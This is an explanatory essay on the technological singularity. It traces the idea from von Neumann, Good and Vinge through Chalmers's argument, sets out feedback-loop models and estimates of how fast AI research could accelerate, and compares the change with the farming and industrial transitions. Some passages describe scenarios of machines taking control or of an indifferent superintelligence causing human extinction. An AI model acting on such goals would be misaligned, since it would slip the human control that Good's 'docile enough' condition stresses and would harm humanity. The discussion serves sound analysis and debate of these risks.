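# The disruption argument about the singularity, and whether machine intelligence would help or harm humanity

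## What the singularity is and how the disruption argument runs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which superhuman intelligence makes technical change so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. The mathematician John von Neumann talked about something like it before his death in 1957. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for it in the 1960s, and the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its present name in 1983 and made it widely known in 1993. For decades the idea was discussed mostly in novels, on internet forums and at a few small institutes, but by 2026 some heads of AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun.

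People who expect a singularity disagree about whether to welcome it. Some foresee an end to disease and poverty, others an end to the human race, and a single author will often list both, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) does in consecutive sentences of *The Singularity*. Both camps expect disruption, meaning change so broad and fast that existing ways of living, working and governing stop functioning. The disruption argument is that superhuman intelligence would lead to such change. Many people go on to conclude that the result would be a disaster. It is easy to take this extra step without noticing, partly because the writers who developed the idea of a singularity meant different things by it.

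### From von Neumann to Vinge

The oldest source is the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann* (1958), which recalls a conversation between them about the accelerating pace of technology and changes in how people live. In Ulam's paraphrase, these changes seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life in its familiar form could not continue. Ulam's record of the conversation is a single sentence, with no mention of thinking machines or of whether the change would be good or bad. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's fairly mild worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. Von Neumann was willing to predict disaster explicitly. Ulam writes that after the Second World War, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

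The idea that machines might overtake humans arose separately. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and at some stage take control. According to the timeline, Good described runaway machine improvement in 1959 and was already pointing to the need for machines with human-friendly goals.

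Good's best-known statement came a few years later, in a paper on what he called the ultraintelligent machine. According to notes reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he drew the paper from talks from 1962 and 1963 and finished it in May 1964. Most writers date it to 1965. Good (1966) defines the machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

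Chalmers spells out a hidden step in the reasoning. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for each successor. If every machine uses this ability, the result is a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines.

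Good's premises don't establish how fast or how high the sequence rises. They would still be true if each step were tiny or took ten years. "Unquestionably" was therefore too strong a word for an explosion, though it might be justified for some increase in intelligence.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, combined the two ideas. Vinge quoted Ulam's report of a historical break and Good's account of the runaway as early descriptions of the event he had in mind, though in his view von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would only get a glut of technology that it never properly absorbed. He thought computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks together with their users might. People might also become more intelligent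 through biology or very close work with machines. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He argues by analogy that there will be a break with the past. Animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans can simulate "what if" scenarios in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran these simulations far faster still would make the future differ from human history roughly as much as humans differ from the lower animals, and existing models of how the world works would be useless.

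### What the word has come to mean

After Vinge, the word "singularity" spread and its meaning broadened. Chalmers distinguishes loose, moderate and strict senses. In the loose sense, a singularity is any situation in which ever faster technical change has unpredictable consequences. In their overview in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues define it about as broadly, as an event or phase that will radically change civilization and perhaps human nature too.

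The strict sense comes from mathematics, where a quantity can run off to infinity at a definite point. Chalmers borrows an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and suppose the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year by the calendar, and the one after that six months. The total is

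2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit inside it. The laws of physics rule this out, as Chalmers says. They may still leave a great deal of room, since he sees no reason to think that the human brain is anywhere near the physical limit.

He uses the word in the moderate sense, in which the singularity is Good's intelligence explosion. Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also use the two terms interchangeably, for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than all of humanity. It is clearer to distinguish them. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines, and a singularity is the turning point that such a loop might bring about. Von Neumann described the turning point without the loop, and a loop that stalled slightly above human level might not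 produce a turning point.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by what AI must improve to sustain the feedback loop: software alone, software and chip design, or software, chip design and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model is quicker than building a factory.

Superintelligence, the end point of the loop, is an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Chalmers describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, though nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. He makes a useful simplification by judging intelligence purely by what a system does, because a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

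Yudkowsky was irritated that people mixed different meanings of "singularity". In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past. The bolder claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can predict the arrival of particular inventions. Yudkowsky lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil here.
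- **Event horizon.** Technology will soon produce minds better than human ones, and the future will then differ in kind from anything so far. The bolder claim, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the chess computer Deep Blue, is that this future is completely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This is Vinge's school.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Minds that are smarter than human can make themselves smarter still. The bolder claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky puts Good and himself here.

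The core claims support one another, but the bold claims contradict one another. A forecaster who extends today's growth in computing power to 2099 is making a prediction that would be impossible if the bold event-horizon view were true. The forecaster also assumes that progress will continue at a human pace long after machines have taken over the work. Quite a few popular accounts do both.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) found three characteristics that careful accounts of the singularity share. The first is superintelligence, which Eden describes as minds so far above ours that IQ scores become meaningless. The second is acceleration, though authors apply it to very different quantities, such as computations per dollar, economic output, or machine intelligence. The third is discontinuity, a break in history rather than fast but steady change, although in some accounts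 the break takes decades. Eden traces the word "singularity" to black holes, where density becomes infinite and an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon.

Eden also thinks that the word covers two opposite scenarios, a usually grim one in which artificial minds overtake people and a usually happy one in which people themselves become superintelligent. This describes the literature fairly, but it is too simple as a guide to what would be good or bad. Chalmers lists cures and an end to poverty among the benefits of the artificial kind. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but he relayed a reviewer's warning that it could create "a rather sinister elite".

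### The argument in four premises

No single text states the disruption argument under that name, and the version below is a reconstruction from several authors.

1. Machines will come to drive progress much faster than people can.
2. Progress at that speed outruns the ability of people and institutions to adapt.
3. So a singularity would disrupt humanity at large.
4. Disruption on that scale would be a disaster.

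Premises (1) and (2) are forecasts, and (3) is the conclusion they are meant to support. Anyone who also accepts (4) must conclude that a singularity would be a disaster for humanity.

Good and Vinge state (1) almost word for word. There is much less support for (2). Ulam reports an impression that human affairs could not go on as before, and Vinge offers his analogy with animals. The analogy conveys how large the step might be, but it doesn't show that people would fail to cope, especially if they had the same machines to help them. The words "at large" in (3) also need a separate defence, because fast progress in laboratories could leave a great many people's lives much as they were.

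Even if all of that can be defended, (3) doesn't say whether humanity would be better or worse off. If a cure for every known disease, the first benefit on Chalmers's list, arrived within a single year, most hospitals would lose most of their patients. Pension funds would owe decades of payments that they had never saved for, and life insurers would have to replace their mortality tables. Existing institutions would stop functioning all over the world, but hardly anyone would want the diseases back. An arms race of warring machines, which is on his list of dangers, would also disrupt humanity at large. Since (3) is true in both cases, it isn't a reason to expect one over the other.

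The gloomy conclusion therefore depends entirely on (4), which is a value judgement and needs a different kind of evidence. *The Singularity* (2012), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, similarly separates the thesis that an intelligence explosion will happen from the thesis that machines above human level would very probably have goals opposed to ours, and judges each on its own. It finds the case for an explosion plausible but gives no probability. It puts the chance of machines that merely exceed human intelligence at about 0.75, and separately considers it more likely than not that a highly competent one would have goals opposed to ours. These are one man's guesses from 2012. The second thesis is also narrower than (4), because people might also be harmed by machines that obey their owners perfectly.

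People arguing about the singularity often shift between disruption, danger and extinction, which are different things. If machines took over most office work within two years, governments that rely on income tax would lose much of their revenue, and much of what schools teach would lose its purpose. Whether this disruption left people worse off would depend on what replaced their salaries. Danger is the chance of serious harm, and it can exist without disruption, as with a machine-designed virus stored in a laboratory freezer. Extinction is the death of every human being. A superintelligence that covered all the world's farmland with power stations for its own use would cause it, even without any ill will towards people. Eden stresses that serious writers fear indifferent machines rather than the malevolent ones in films.

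Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. He imagined minds equal to human ones surviving as components inside larger machines, some of them doing nothing but signal processing.

### Who rejects which premise

Optimists can accept the argument through (3), but they deny (4). Those who look forward to amplified human intelligence expect a complete break with the past, after which people will have overcome disease, ageing and hunger. *Philosophical Disquisitions* describes another group, the "AI-topians", who believe that more intelligence makes good outcomes more likely and therefore want more of it as quickly as possible.

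Good belongs at least partly with them. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. This is close to the reverse of (4), since the danger is in failing to build the machine. He had no doubt about the upheaval, and in a passage collected at organism.earth he expects the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

Good writes that the machine will be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain how they can keep control of it. The first half of Good's sentence contains premise (1) and a fair amount of (3), because a species that no longer needs to invent anything has lost one of its oldest occupations. Later writers tend to leave out the condition in the second half. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, and so does a piece on Good in Gizmodo, which marks the omission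 with an ellipsis. The omission doesn't affect Chalmers's immediate argument, which is that an explosion would happen, but the condition is the only part of the sentence that bears on whether the explosion would be welcome.

Vinge's position is harder to classify. He calls the post-human era potentially "pretty bad", then describes a golden age that includes immortality, and finally suggests that the new era is too different to fit the old frame of good and evil. That leaves (4) neither true nor false. Similarly, if the future beyond the singularity is completely unpredictable, as the bold event-horizon claim holds, then nobody can predict either a disaster or a paradise there.

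Sceptics reject an earlier step in the argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come near human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect them to exceed it by several orders of magnitude. If he is right, (1) loses its usual support, but it might still be true. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims, which he regards as highly contentious but worth serious consideration, and a very large number of machines at roughly human level might still make progress much faster than people could alone. *Philosophical Disquisitions* similarly argues that if machines exceeded human intelligence and then stopped improving, many of the consequences, good and bad, would be the same as after an explosion, though perhaps less severe.

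Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but denies that they would mark a break with the past. Chaisson tracks the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, across galaxies, living things and aeroplanes, and concludes that on a cosmic scale the next step need not be more important than earlier ones. Eden calls this a powerful counterargument, and it may well be one against the idea that the singularity would be a unique event in the history of the universe. But it does little to weaken (2), because a step that is ordinary on a cosmic scale can still come too fast for a parliament. Rejecting (2) would require evidence about how quickly parliaments, firms and families have managed to change before.

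Vinge described what the world would look like if (1) were false. The design work behind each new generation of computers would prove too complex to automate, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age and as the end of progress.

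## Whether machines could speed up progress that much

People who accept premise (1), that machines will come to drive progress much faster than people can, usually expect an intelligence explosion. In arguing for one, Chalmers distinguishes three grades of machine: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and AI++, which is superintelligent.

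1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. The timetable is generous, allowing centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the others.

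He has two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence with no foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it much faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

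The extension premise depends on whether people build the first AI by a method that is easy to improve. Human reproduction yields human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce geniuses by getting better at reproducing. Similarly, a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is easier to improve because developers can refine the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since today's leading systems come from machine learning, the premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

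Amplification is the weak point because Good's reasoning gives a sequence of ever better machines, but the steps could be tiny. Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. If the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

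His evidence for the thesis is a remark about Alan Turing, whose modest lead over ordinary people in design ability seems to have let him design a computer when they could design little of note. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, and the thesis needs better evidence.

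Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. He finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Whether the second capacity follows the first matters a good deal for the evidence from 2026.

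### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have replaced the proportionality thesis with a number that researchers can try to measure. The version here follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The number, r, is how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Software quality is roughly how much useful work a system gets out of a given amount of computing power. If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling software quality is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers.

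If A is software quality and E is research effort, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers add when they all work at once. r is λ divided by β.

In this example, the first doubling of quality takes 12 months and λ is 1, so there is no penalty for parallel work. Each doubling of quality also doubles the workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

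| r | Work for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling | First five doublings, in months | Sum of the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | about 41 months |
| 1.25 | × 1.74 | × 0.87 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | about 93 months |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | no finite sum |
| 0.5 | × 4 | × 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | no finite sum |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so some limit must stop the acceleration first, and the model implies only that progress keeps speeding up until then. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the fifth takes 16 years. The proportionality thesis corresponds to r = 1, where each round brings the same percentage gain and progress doesn't accelerate. If researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, λ is below 1 and both the acceleration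 and the slowdown are gentler, but the dividing line between them stays at r = 1.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour, in which the same sort of researcher becomes ever cheaper to run, rather than an explosion of intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because an AI system could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

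### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Recent software improvements have doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate and averaging the three subfields, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months of full automation.

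These figures are very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values at which the loop fizzles out. The 17-month estimate also depends on an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. That is an odd assumption, because Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

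Earlier work on software in general suggests the same. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses an estimate of about 1.25 by Ege Erdil and colleagues, based on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers their work suggestive but not conclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence. The survey predates most of the progress described below.

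The estimates may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same years as software improved, and some improvements only help at large scale. Part of what looks like better software may therefore be the effect of more chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run. Most also treat greater capability as equivalent to more researchers, although it may be impossible to replace one very good researcher with any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field, which could push the result either way. It seems somewhat more likely than not that r is above 1, but the figure of 17 months deserves much less confidence.

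All of this concerns a future in which machines do the whole job. For the present, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

- how much software improves as research effort grows (about 1);
- how much research effort rises as AI systems become more capable;
- how much more capable the systems become as software improves (about 6.5, on a scale derived from an index that pools many benchmarks).

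If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. For that to happen, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, which puts the product near 0.6. This figure is rough. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while an Anthropic report on one of its own models put the gain at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues are more confident that the effect is growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

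### Chips and training runs

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a working day of AI research. If models were as good as expert researchers and took no more computing power to run than they do now, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

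Those 20 million would soon be waiting for chips, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest went into experiments. If experiments limit how fast research can go, a larger workforce won't help much.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour and computing power are substitutes, so that more labour can make up for scarce chips, or complements, so that each is needed to make use of the other. The two were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced systems.

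The disagreement is mainly about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn about a giant model only from an experiment that grows in proportion to it, a software-only explosion looks impossible. More efficient algorithms wouldn't change this, because they make the giant model and the experiment more efficient to the same degree. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better researchers might learn to do this more reliably. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say who is right. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. An easier option would be to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers and the same chips.

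Even unlimited chips wouldn't help with work that AI systems can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and models research as a set of tasks in which slow progress on one holds back the others. Greater efficiency means more AI labour from each chip, and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If a system couldn't judge which experiments were worth running, a million copies of it would still have to wait for a person to decide.

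Progress is also limited by the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord thinks modellers have neglected. He proves that capability can only become infinite by a definite date if the rounds shrink towards zero length, and quickly enough. If each round has a fixed minimum length, this can't happen, however large the improvements are. Training runs can now take three months or more. In the example with r = 2, the doubling time falls to three months after about 31 months. To keep up that pace from then on, either the runs must get shorter or each one must deliver more than a doubling.

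Ord finds it very unlikely that the loop can become arbitrarily short. He describes a plausible course in which growth speeds up as machines take over the work, settles into a very fast exponential, and then flattens out near some ceiling. That would rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but it would not undermine premise (1), since steady growth at machine speed could still be far faster than anything people achieve on their own.

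### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will accelerate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is stronger than premise (1). He first says that this claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that it is physically possible isn't enough. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model that extrapolated population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Defenders can answer that their models don't just extend a curve, but use the ordinary economics of research and make one unusual assumption, that the product of the research can do the research. This reduces their burden of proof but doesn't remove it, because the estimates of r come from past trends.

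Good ideas also become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machines would have the same trouble because the easy discoveries are gone. That is true, but r already includes this effect. At r = 2, each doubling needs 41% more work than the last, but progress still speeds up because the workforce grows even faster. Chipmakers kept transistor counts doubling about every two years, as Moore's law describes, by adding people and money, but they couldn't do so indefinitely. The United States took seven decades to increase its number of researchers a hundredfold, whereas Chan and colleagues think that a fully automated workforce could grow that much in months or years.

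The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest doesn't, the whole can't go more than ten times as fast. Mines, factories and power stations take time to build. A loop that runs on software alone avoids most of these delays but has its own bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training where results are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. A mathematical model by Tom Davidson and colleagues still allows for an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. But even if bottlenecks limited an explosion to a tenfold speedup, that would be more than enough for premise (1).

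Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the chips overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply to hardware, but better algorithms alone have cut the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Software must have a ceiling too, though nobody knows how high it is. Ord lists several possible causes, including the shortage of training data and the limits of neural networks as a design, and he warns that an explosion could stall well below the limits of intelligence itself.

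The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Ord has a good reply about chess. The usual rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds of winning. It is unclear which scale measures intelligence, so Thorstad can fairly say that talk of "orders of magnitude" of intelligence has no clear meaning. But premise (1) is about the pace of discovery, which people can measure without agreeing on what intelligence is.

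Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the growth of intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making a further improvement. Bostrom imagines, for instance, that engineers copy a human brain into a computer and then quickly find ways to make it run better. Thorstad accepts that engineers might do this, but sees no reason to think such improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence. Researchers studying r use data to address the same question, but their results so far are too uncertain to meet the burden of proof he sets. His case against growth through many orders of magnitude therefore stands for now, though it is much weaker against a speed-up of five or ten times.

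### Whether it has already begun

In 2026 several technology leaders said that the singularity had arrived, and *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said so in January. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1st. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, spoke only of "the foothills", while Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, ABC News, 2026).

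Whether they are right depends on the definition. They probably are if it only requires ever faster technical change with unpredictable consequences, though people could have said the same in 1995. ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, which is also true if it means that AI systems do some of the work on their successors. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" just as broadly, for cases where people still do nearly everything and for cases where the gains soon run out. But Good's intelligence explosion requires a loop strong enough to keep accelerating, and the estimate of 0.6 suggests that the loop isn't that strong yet.

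The Collisons' claim is weakest if a singularity means that human affairs can't continue as before. According to Kahn, their evidence is that the number of companies incorporated through Stripe more than doubled, new sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. These figures are remarkable, but they describe a boom in small businesses, which are a fairly traditional form of human activity.

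Inside the AI companies, the change is larger. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 they will be able to complete projects that would take a person several months.

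None of these figures measures the speed of research. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains haven't reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

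Mathematics provides the best evidence for premise (1). In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 outstanding problems, some of them famous. No human group has ever worked at that pace. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof. Developers have made much of their recent progress by training models on tasks whose answers a machine can check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI advances quickly in mathematics, coding and the improvement of algorithms but not in most of the work that the economy depends on. Chalmers allowed for this gap between a capacity that amplifies itself and the capacities people care about.

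So premise (1) already holds for parts of mathematics, and it may soon hold for AI research. In biology, where experiments can take as long as cells need to grow, it remains a forecast. Even in mathematics, machines have sped up only part of the work. Kahn reports that mathematicians will need months, perhaps years, to understand OpenAI's proofs.

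## Whether faster progress would disrupt everyone's life

OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers gave mathematicians months of reading but hardly changed the working week of a nurse or a bus driver. The disruption argument needs more than fast progress in one field. Premise (2) is that progress at machine speed is faster than people and institutions can adapt to. The words "at large" in (3) add the separate claim that this happens to most of humanity.

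Disruption has four dimensions. Breadth is the share of people whose lives change. Speed matters only relative to how fast people and institutions can adapt. Ten years is plenty of time for a restaurant to change its business but very little for a pension fund whose promises run for fifty years. Depth is how much of a life changes, from one tool at work to the way a family gets its food. Reversibility is whether a society could go back if it regretted the change. Premise (2) is only about speed, but past upheavals also differed greatly in breadth, depth and reversibility.

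### Farming and factories

The turn to farming was extremely slow. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the farming population doubled about every 900 years. At that rate, it grew by less than 6% over a 70-year life, which a villager would hardly have noticed, and people had dozens of generations to adjust their customs.

Even so, farming seems to have made people less healthy. In a collection of studies that Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published in 1984, health declined in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming. In *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (2011), Amanda Mummert and colleagues reviewed later studies, most of which found that people became shorter as they relied more on crops. The likely causes include seasonal hunger, dependence on a single crop, and infections that spread in crowded settlements.

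Skeletons are difficult evidence to interpret, though. Height depends on ancestry as well as food, and in much of Europe incoming farmers largely replaced the foragers. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Measured against those predictions, the first farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers. A further correction for ancestry cut the gap to 2.8 centimetres, which could be due to chance. Bone damage is also an unreliable sign of poor health, because an infection that kills quickly leaves no marks on the skeleton, while one that a person survives for years may. Health probably declined, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

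Farming was also practically irreversible. Hanson counts seven doublings of the economy in the farming era, which is more than hundredfold growth. Most people lived near subsistence, so the population grew by nearly as much. Long before the era ended, a region could not have returned to foraging without most of its people starving. A change can therefore be broad, deep, permanent and bad for people's health even if it happens very slowly.

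Britain's industrial revolution was much faster, and wages give a rough measure of how well workers kept up. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, as the pause was ending.

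In Allen's model, new technology made capital more valuable and profits rose. Owners invested part of their profits, and once they had built up enough capital for the technology, wages grew in line with productivity. On this account, the economy took about two generations to adjust, so a weaver who started work in 1790 would have been old or dead by the time wages caught up.

Other economic historians dispute the size of the gap. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of national output and found that output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. Estimates of wage growth over the same period vary more. They are 12% in the series that Allen quotes, 18% with Allen's own cost-of-living index, 35% according to Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and 46.5% according to Gregory Clark. If Clark is right, there was no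 pause. Allen and Crafts both reject Clark's series, and Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's.

Even with Allen's wage series, Crafts finds that wages kept fairly close to output until 1820. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 16% and wages by 12%. A wider gap opened in the 1820s and had mostly closed by 1850. Crafts also points out that the population was growing about three times as fast as before. In earlier centuries, that much population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter, so a small rise was a good result.

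These corrections weaken the best historical case for premise (2), because they shorten the period in which workers as a group fell behind. They also show that the growth rate is a poor measure of disruption. Output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770, yet in that time factories and steam engines changed where many people lived and how they worked, and handloom weavers lost their trade.

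Rapid growth can also come without radical new technology. The economist Paul Krugman gives the productivity boom after the Second World War as an example. He agrees that electrification, which was radical, took a long time to produce benefits.

| Case | Breadth | Speed relative to adaptation | Depth | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to farming | Eventually almost everyone | Very slow | Very deep: food, settlement and disease | Practically none once populations had grown |
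| British industrialisation | Most of Britain, later much of the world | Too fast for some trades, and for wages during at least a few decades | Deep: work, home and town | Very little |
| Electrification | Most people in rich countries | Slow, over decades | Deep for factories and housework | Possible, but ruinously expensive |

### What a third jump in growth would mean

Hanson treats farming and industry as two jumps of the same kind. In each era the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate, then switched quite suddenly to a rate 60 to 250 times as fast. If machines that can do most mental work set off another jump of this size, the figures would be as follows.

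| Era | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.7% |
| Next era, if 60 times as fast | 3 months | 16-fold |
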